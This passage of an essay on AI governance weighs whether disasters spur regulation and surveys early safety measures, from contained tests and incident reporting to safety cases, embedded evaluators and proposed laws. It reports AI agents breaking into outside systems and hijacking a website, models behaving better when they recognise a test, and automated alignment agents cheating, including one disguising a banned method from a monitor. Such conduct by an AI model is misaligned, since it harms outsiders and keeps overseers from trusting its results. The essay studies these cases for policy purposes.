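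Chernobyl shows that rival governments can act quickly when the cause is clear, the harm is shared and a trusted institution is ready. No international body for AI has comparable standing. The two conventions are also a poor model for handling an unrecoverable failure, because early notice and emergency help are useful only to people who survive the accident. Even with the same institution in place, the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, which received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, produced only a non-binding action plan.

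### COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic is a more discouraging precedent. It caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, far more than any nuclear accident. Smaller outbreaks had already given governments warning. SARS spread internationally in 2003 and led to stronger reporting rules in 2005. After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, experts called for better preparation, but governments did not agree to any binding measures.

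Scientists responded to COVID-19 by developing vaccines and sharing genetic data remarkably quickly, but governments did much less to prevent the next pandemic. Members of the World Health Organization agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty and adopted one in 2025 without the United States. The treaty has no direct means of enforcement and left disagreements about sharing dangerous pathogens unresolved. Countries have also done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment, monitor sewage for new diseases or clean the air in buildings.

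Yudkowsky and Soares point to a narrower failure, which is that the pandemic did not lead to broad restrictions on research that makes viruses more infectious or lethal. Experts were already worried about this research before 2020 because laboratories sometimes leak. Scientists still dispute whether a leak caused the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance of one should have been enough to stop the riskiest experiments, which few researchers carry out and which have produced little benefit. They think the dispute over the pandemic's origin may even have made restrictions harder to agree on by politicizing them. In August 2025 the research was still largely unrestricted worldwide, although the American government seemed inclined to stop funding it.

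Christiano drew a similar lesson. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to a new challenge with very large stakes, and the pandemic made him less confident that it would.

Three precedents cannot establish a rule, but in these cases the size of the disaster clearly did not determine the response. The nuclear industry changed after Three Mile Island, which killed nobody at the time, yet some of the most obvious precautions were not taken after COVID-19 killed millions. It mattered more whether people agreed on the cause and whether an organisation was ready with a remedy. People could easily dispute the cause of an AI disaster, as they did with the pandemic. If someone used an AI system to design a virus, the virus might show no sign of it. The developer's records might not help either, since the person could have divided the work among several accounts and models, or used a model that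 ran on a private computer.

### When a disaster leads to the wrong response

A government that does respond may address the wrong danger. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, developers might blame the terrorist and ask for permission to hurry ahead with AI that could defend against the next one. If the terrorist had tricked the system into ignoring its safeguards, developers might argue that a more intelligent system would have noticed the trick. Both claims could be partly true, but they would turn a disaster involving a weak system into an argument for building a stronger one, without addressing the danger that the stronger system itself might pose.

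Military uses could have the same effect. A country that saw a rival's AI win a battle or shut down a power grid would probably want a better system of its own. Its leaders would blame the enemy rather than the technology, and would give little thought to how either side was developing AI. A severe enough disaster could also exhaust the governments that were supposed to respond, while the companies continued their research.

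Rules aimed at the wrong problem can also do harm, because they use up the attention a disaster creates and may make people feel protected. A law written after an AI-assisted cyberattack might require companies to check who their customers are. That could stop some criminals, but it wouldn't address agents that attack outsiders during a company's own tests, as OpenAI's did.

Yudkowsky and Soares do see one way a small disaster could lead to a much broader response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, carried out by terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq. Some American officials had already wanted to do so and used the attacks as an excuse. Governments might similarly use an accident with a fairly weak AI system as an excuse to ban superintelligence, but only if officials in several countries already wanted a ban and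 had prepared for the opportunity.

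## Safety measures that do not wait for a first failure

In the earlier races, a survivable disaster showed engineers where to look for a fault and gave managers a reason to stop that everyone could understand. Sometimes it also led to rules for a whole industry. After the Comet crashes, for example, Britain began to require fatigue tests on complete cabins. People who want AI developers to act before a disaster have to find faults without an accident, justify a delay over harm that nobody has seen, and keep rivals from taking advantage of the delay.

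### Making a model fail on purpose

NASA's engineers set fire to a full-size test cabin only after a fire in a real one had killed three astronauts. AI developers can run a similar test early by giving a model the chance to misbehave in a simulated setting. Anthropic added such a test to its pre-release checks after its models broke into outside systems. The model is given a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it has to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text. The exercise has no permitted solution, and its environment is misconfigured in much the same way as those where the real break-ins happened.

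A test like this takes far less time than a halted training run, and a developer can run it without anyone's permission. But provoking a failure is safe only if the agents can't act outside the test environment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also in a test.

A reassuring test result can also be dangerously misleading. De Havilland's test cabin survived because an earlier overload had strengthened it. An AI model may pass because it recognises the test and behaves better than it otherwise would. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, as Mythos 5 did when it concluded that a real computer system was a simulation.

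Companies mostly decide for themselves what to do after a bad test result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that the major developers already test their models before release, but he doubts that either tests or audits have any binding force.

### Reporting near misses

A company that reports a near miss helps its rivals learn from it but attracts bad publicity. These reports can be valuable. Anthropic, for example, searched its own records only after OpenAI's disclosure. But companies do not always report such incidents. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website and used it as a bulletin board for other agents. OpenAI officials kept this quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in.

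A legal duty would remove developers' choice about whether to report incidents. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed requiring the largest developers to report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days, according to The Decoder. New York State's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give frontier developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

Reporting incidents takes very little time, so a competitor has less reason to resist it than to resist most other measures. But it covers only what someone has noticed, and Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest of its incidents.

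### Alignment research by AI systems

Current AI systems might help find and correct faults in their successors while people can still check the work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August. They built automated alignment researchers, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, and had them try to reduce ten known failures in much smaller models. The failures included deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, cheating on tasks and seeking power.

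Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same cycle.

1. The agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then chose a training method.
2. It described the method in a short paper before seeing any result, so that it could not adjust the explanation afterwards.
3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
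4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate evaluator scored the model on three to five public tests, and checked that it had not become clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{original score}}$$

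A model that went from 40 to 70 out of 100 would have closed half the gap to 100. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 90, 90 and 0 percent of the gap on three tests would therefore score 0, while one that closed 60 percent on all three would score 60, although the ordinary average is 60 percent in both cases. This made it hard to succeed by exploiting one easy test.

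For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on an extra test that the agents never saw. Most of the gains held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. On the seven failures these people addressed, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the people 20 percent. The comparison was uneven, because each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which inflates it. The difference in price is easier to interpret. An agent cost about $4 an hour in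 model use, and the researchers paid the people $150.

Another experiment was closer to the task that developers will eventually face. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

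These are strong results for failures that someone already knows how to measure. They provide much less evidence about the failure that matters most here, an AI system seizing power. The study measured power seeking in a model with about three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which is too small to seize power. Its score therefore cannot show what a system would do if it had a chance of succeeding.

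The agents also cheated in at least 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of the cheats resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but a few tried to disguise a banned one. One agent planned to "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. But the researchers note that these agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and the monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots.

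*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) describes a danger that remains even if no agent cheats. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated researchers could make systematic mistakes that neither people nor other agents spot, and developers would then be confident in a system that was not aligned. Failing to find a solution would be safer, because the developers would know they had failed.

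Regulators don't have to force companies to automate this research, because it is cheap and improves their products. But AI speeds up work on capabilities too. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, because some serious failures may appear only during work that lasts for days, so each experiment on them would take a long time.

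### Making the case before the training

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, made before that use begins. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases and discusses how they should work for frontier AI. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring them before frontier training continues. A requirement that applied only before a product's release would have come too late for the break-ins of 2026, which all happened during training or testing.

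OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July show how this might work. A safety case for them would have had to claim that no agent could reach the internet, and support this with the sandbox's design and its record in earlier runs. Anyone assembling that record should have found that agents had got online in May. The claim would then have failed, and the tests could not have restarted on 7 July until someone had dealt with the problem.

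Like SUBSAFE, a safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. This gives managers a reason to delay that does not depend on an accident. It also puts a developer at a disadvantage in a race, because a developer with incomplete evidence has to stop while a rival without the same obligation can carry on.

The argument in a safety case can also be wrong or insincere. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people, and a British inquiry later found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers. Mowshowitz similarly finds risk reports useful when companies write them in good faith, but thinks they would be easy to game.

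A safety case therefore needs a critical reviewer with the power to reject it. OpenAI has asked for laws that could create such a reviewer. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do, and promises support for state legislation until Congress acts.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, which an international panel of experts writes for governments, describes the problem of when to act as an "evidence dilemma". Governments may impose measures that prove unnecessary if they act early, but may leave people exposed to harm if they wait for stronger evidence.

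Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing AI development in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cheating. He thinks today's models are capable enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. But governments are slow, as he points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

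Some critics think early rules would address the wrong things. An article in Lawfare argues that many state and federal bills treat AI as a static, uniform technology, so their definitions may not cover later models that work quite differently. The modifications made to the Comet after the Elba crash did not fix the fault, even though investigators had wreckage to examine, and legislators trying to prevent an accident that has not happened have less evidence. Anthropic's June proposal would partly address this problem by having the government review its criteria at least once a year and eventually define dangerous models by what they can do instead of how much computing power went into them.

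The dilemma is less severe for measures that produce evidence. Contained tests, incident reports and outside inspectors would be useful even to someone who doubts the danger, because they could also show that it is smaller than people fear. Amodei, quoted in Lawfare, says the search for evidence "must be intellectually honest" enough to allow that result. Halting a training run is harder to defend to a sceptic, because the time is lost if the danger was never real.

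The earlier model, which uses invented numbers, suggests that even fairly crude early measures can be worthwhile, but only if they address the right danger.

### What competitors have agreed to

In early December 2026 the main attempts to bind frontier developers stood as follows.

| Measure | Status | Who can enforce it | Delay it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Rewritten in February 2026 | Anthropic | No pause if Anthropic lacks a clear lead |
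| Embedded evaluators | At work at Anthropic; OpenAI has promised the same | The companies that admit them | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed by six companies | Nobody outside the companies | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | In effect from 1 January 2027 | The state's attorney general | None |
| Amodei's proposed federal law | A proposal | An agency able to block training or release | 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to improve the next |

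The only fixed delay is in the last row, and it is not yet law.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows why one company's promise is fragile. The policy requires stronger safeguards as models reach certain levels of capability, and it used to include a pledge to pause if those safeguards were inadequate. The February version dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the two-team race model, in which a team that stays careful loses out when its rival cuts precautions.

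Seven months later Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, because he thought AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and a more capable swarm with the same faults as the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He wanted developers to let in independent evaluators, democratic countries to coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and the United States to seek an understanding with authoritarian governments.

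Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model would limit misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the attacks on outsiders by agents that had not yet been released.

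Others doubted that Anthropic meant it. Discussing an earlier appeal by the company, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he thinks Amodei wants to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Scientific American).

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced several voluntary safety measures at Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) describes them in detail. The company postponed the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It will use the time to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others.

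The delay is only partly a counterexample to the claim that racers wait for a disaster. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted it, but the July break-in was among his reasons for wanting to slow down. He called six weeks substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But if METR's estimate of a doubled pace held for a year, a company that stopped for six weeks would still make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks as it used to make in 92.

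Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent that day, 11 days after its stock market debut. Investors apparently did not mind the delay, though they may have been reacting to something else. The same essay described how quickly Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and shares in several software companies fell.

### Inspectors who cannot stop the work

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei wants evaluators to check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished models. He points to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. METR had only six days at OpenAI after the July break-in, on narrow terms, so having evaluators there permanently would be a large improvement.

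Giving evaluators access takes some of a developer's staff time and puts its trade secrets at risk. Mowshowitz praises the companies for letting evaluators in, but says they have not provided the full access they promised because they want to keep their intellectual property secret.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, has a similar weakness. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of oversight: controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. But the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), and it is not a law (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering giving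 it legal force at the time, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but at the end of November Amodei was still asking for legislation.

A company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Anthropic's June proposal would address this with a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies. Even a strict evaluator may lack the power to stop anything, as NASA's reviewers did before the loss of *Columbia*.

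### State laws and a federal speed limit

Laws can bind companies that would not adopt safety measures voluntarily. The RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for a company like Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public in November. Illinois has a different kind of law, on audits, and its value will depend on how independent the auditors are.

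Companies may also treat compliance as separate from safety. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and kept its own policy. He thinks this shows that a company will submit one document for the law and use another in practice.

Amodei's proposed federal law would go much further. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, not just before selling it. A government agency, or testers it licensed, would examine the model, and the authorities could block training or release if the safeguards were too weak. States could still pass stricter rules, and obeying the law would not protect a careless company from being sued.

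The most direct limit on the race is a waiting period. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design and build better successors without people. A developer that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, which would give researchers time to study it. The agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version, during which it can still use the model for safety and security research if internal checks find it safe.

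If every American developer had to wait, none would fall behind another, but they could all lose ground to China, whose models Amodei estimates are 6 to 12 months behind. In the worst case, each wait would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because developers could keep selling the new model and doing research with older ones. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, and that this weakens the objection. Amodei would protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips.

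A slowdown that included China would need a way to prove that each side had slowed. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could carry news of an accident quickly, but it would not show either government how fast the other's companies were training their next models.
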